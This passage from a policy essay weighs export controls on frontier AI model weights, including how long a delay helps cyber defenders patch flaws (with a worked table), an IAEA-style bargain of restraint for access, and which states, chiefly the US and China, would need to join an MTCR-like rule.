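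Their argument about trust is good, but the one about chips is weaker. The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them, and according to the Reuters report, the same controls preserved the American lead. The argument about markets, like the Cato Institute's objection to the 2025 rule, is also weaker where customers can still use hosted models. The exception is customers that insist on running the model themselves, but American developers mostly don't offer those customers their best models today.

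Just Security's article accepts that controls cause delays and impose real burdens, but says they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Both claims can be true, and a government worried about misuse may care more about the delays than about which country leads.

Sharma adds that countries come to depend on a supplier's next release rather than on the file they already have. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 can keep it forever, but it will want a better model next year. So an agreement covering only future models could still give suppliers some influence over countries that have older ones.

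### What a delay is worth

Selected organizations got Claude Mythos Preview early so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. If the developer exported the weights freely, defenders would have no head start. If it refuses to export them, the head start lasts until a rival releases a comparable model or someone steals the original. The head start can therefore last at most about as long as the best open-weight models take to catch up.

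How much that helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and that defenders fix half of those remaining in every period of *h* months. After a lag of *L* months, the share still open to attack is

0.5^(*L* / *h*).

| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 6% | 1% |
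| 3 months | 63% | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 89% | 79% | 67% |

The one-month row might describe a web browser that updates itself, and the twelve-month row hospital equipment that engineers have to update by hand. After four months, nearly all of the browser's flaws would be fixed, but the hospital equipment would still have most of its flaws. Fixes can make things worse for users who are slow to install them, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

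Defenders also need enough people. Epoch AI found a 262 percent rise in reported weaknesses for May. If a team that could just keep up with 100 reports a month saw the same rise, it would get 362 a month and have 1,048 known flaws waiting after four months. Extra time would help that team only if it hired more engineers or used AI to write and test the fixes.

Even a short lag is valuable if it persists, because defenders get the same head start with every new model. It helps much less against biological weapons, because five months is long enough to fix security flaws in a browser but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

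### Trading restraint for access

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlined a broader bargain in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (July 2023). Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centers used for training, and monitor who trains very capable models. Countries that accepted these limits would get easier access to the best models for peaceful work. For example, a scientist could use a model for research but not to make a biological weapon.

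Scharre's bargain resembles the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy if they promise not to build bombs. Carl Robichaud of the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy agreed that most states join the agency for that help. But he wasn't sure AI needed an equivalent, since the market might spread the benefits without one.

That doubt was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now, because the June order showed that the market does not guarantee foreign customers continued access. Scharre also thought controlled access was becoming more practical because leading laboratories were giving up open releases, but Chinese developers have since moved toward them.

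The political scientist Robert Trager knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered vital to their security and could not replace. This is a strong objection to limits on training, but a weaker one to a rule modelled on Category I, which would restrict only what members passed on and let them build whatever they liked, just as the MTCR's founders kept their own missiles.

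### Which states would have to join

| State | Why the rule needs it | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its companies have the best closed models | Other suppliers would not sell what it refuses |
| China | Its companies publish the best open-weight models | Less risk of attacks that use those models, and a say in the rules |
| Japan, France and others with capable developers | They could become the next outside supplier | Guaranteed hosted access to the best models |
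| States with large data centers for AI | Foreign developers may keep copies of their weights there | A steadier supply of chips and models |

The rule could begin with the United States and China. Other countries could join later, much as the MTCR grew from seven members to 35, but they would have to join before their own developers caught up.

China would give up the most, because many foreign customers choose Chinese models so that they can run them themselves without trusting a Chinese company. Chinese developers also earn money from hosted access, which the rule would allow, and Alibaba uses Qwen to draw customers to its cloud. But a ministry that worries about depending on an American provider is unlikely to feel safer depending on a Chinese one.

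The United States would therefore have to offer something in return, as it did for China's missile promises. It could offer advanced chips, but China may value them less than American officials assume. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, China discouraged its own laboratories from buying it because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. A role in writing the rules might appeal more to China, which the MTCR's members never let in.

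The two governments would probably find it easiest to start with hacking. America's June order was about cyber capabilities, and China's draft would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use these to agree on a test for dangerous hacking ability and to warn each other before a developer publishes a model that passes it. A warning is much weaker than a presumption of denial, but it would give defenders in both countries some time to prepare.
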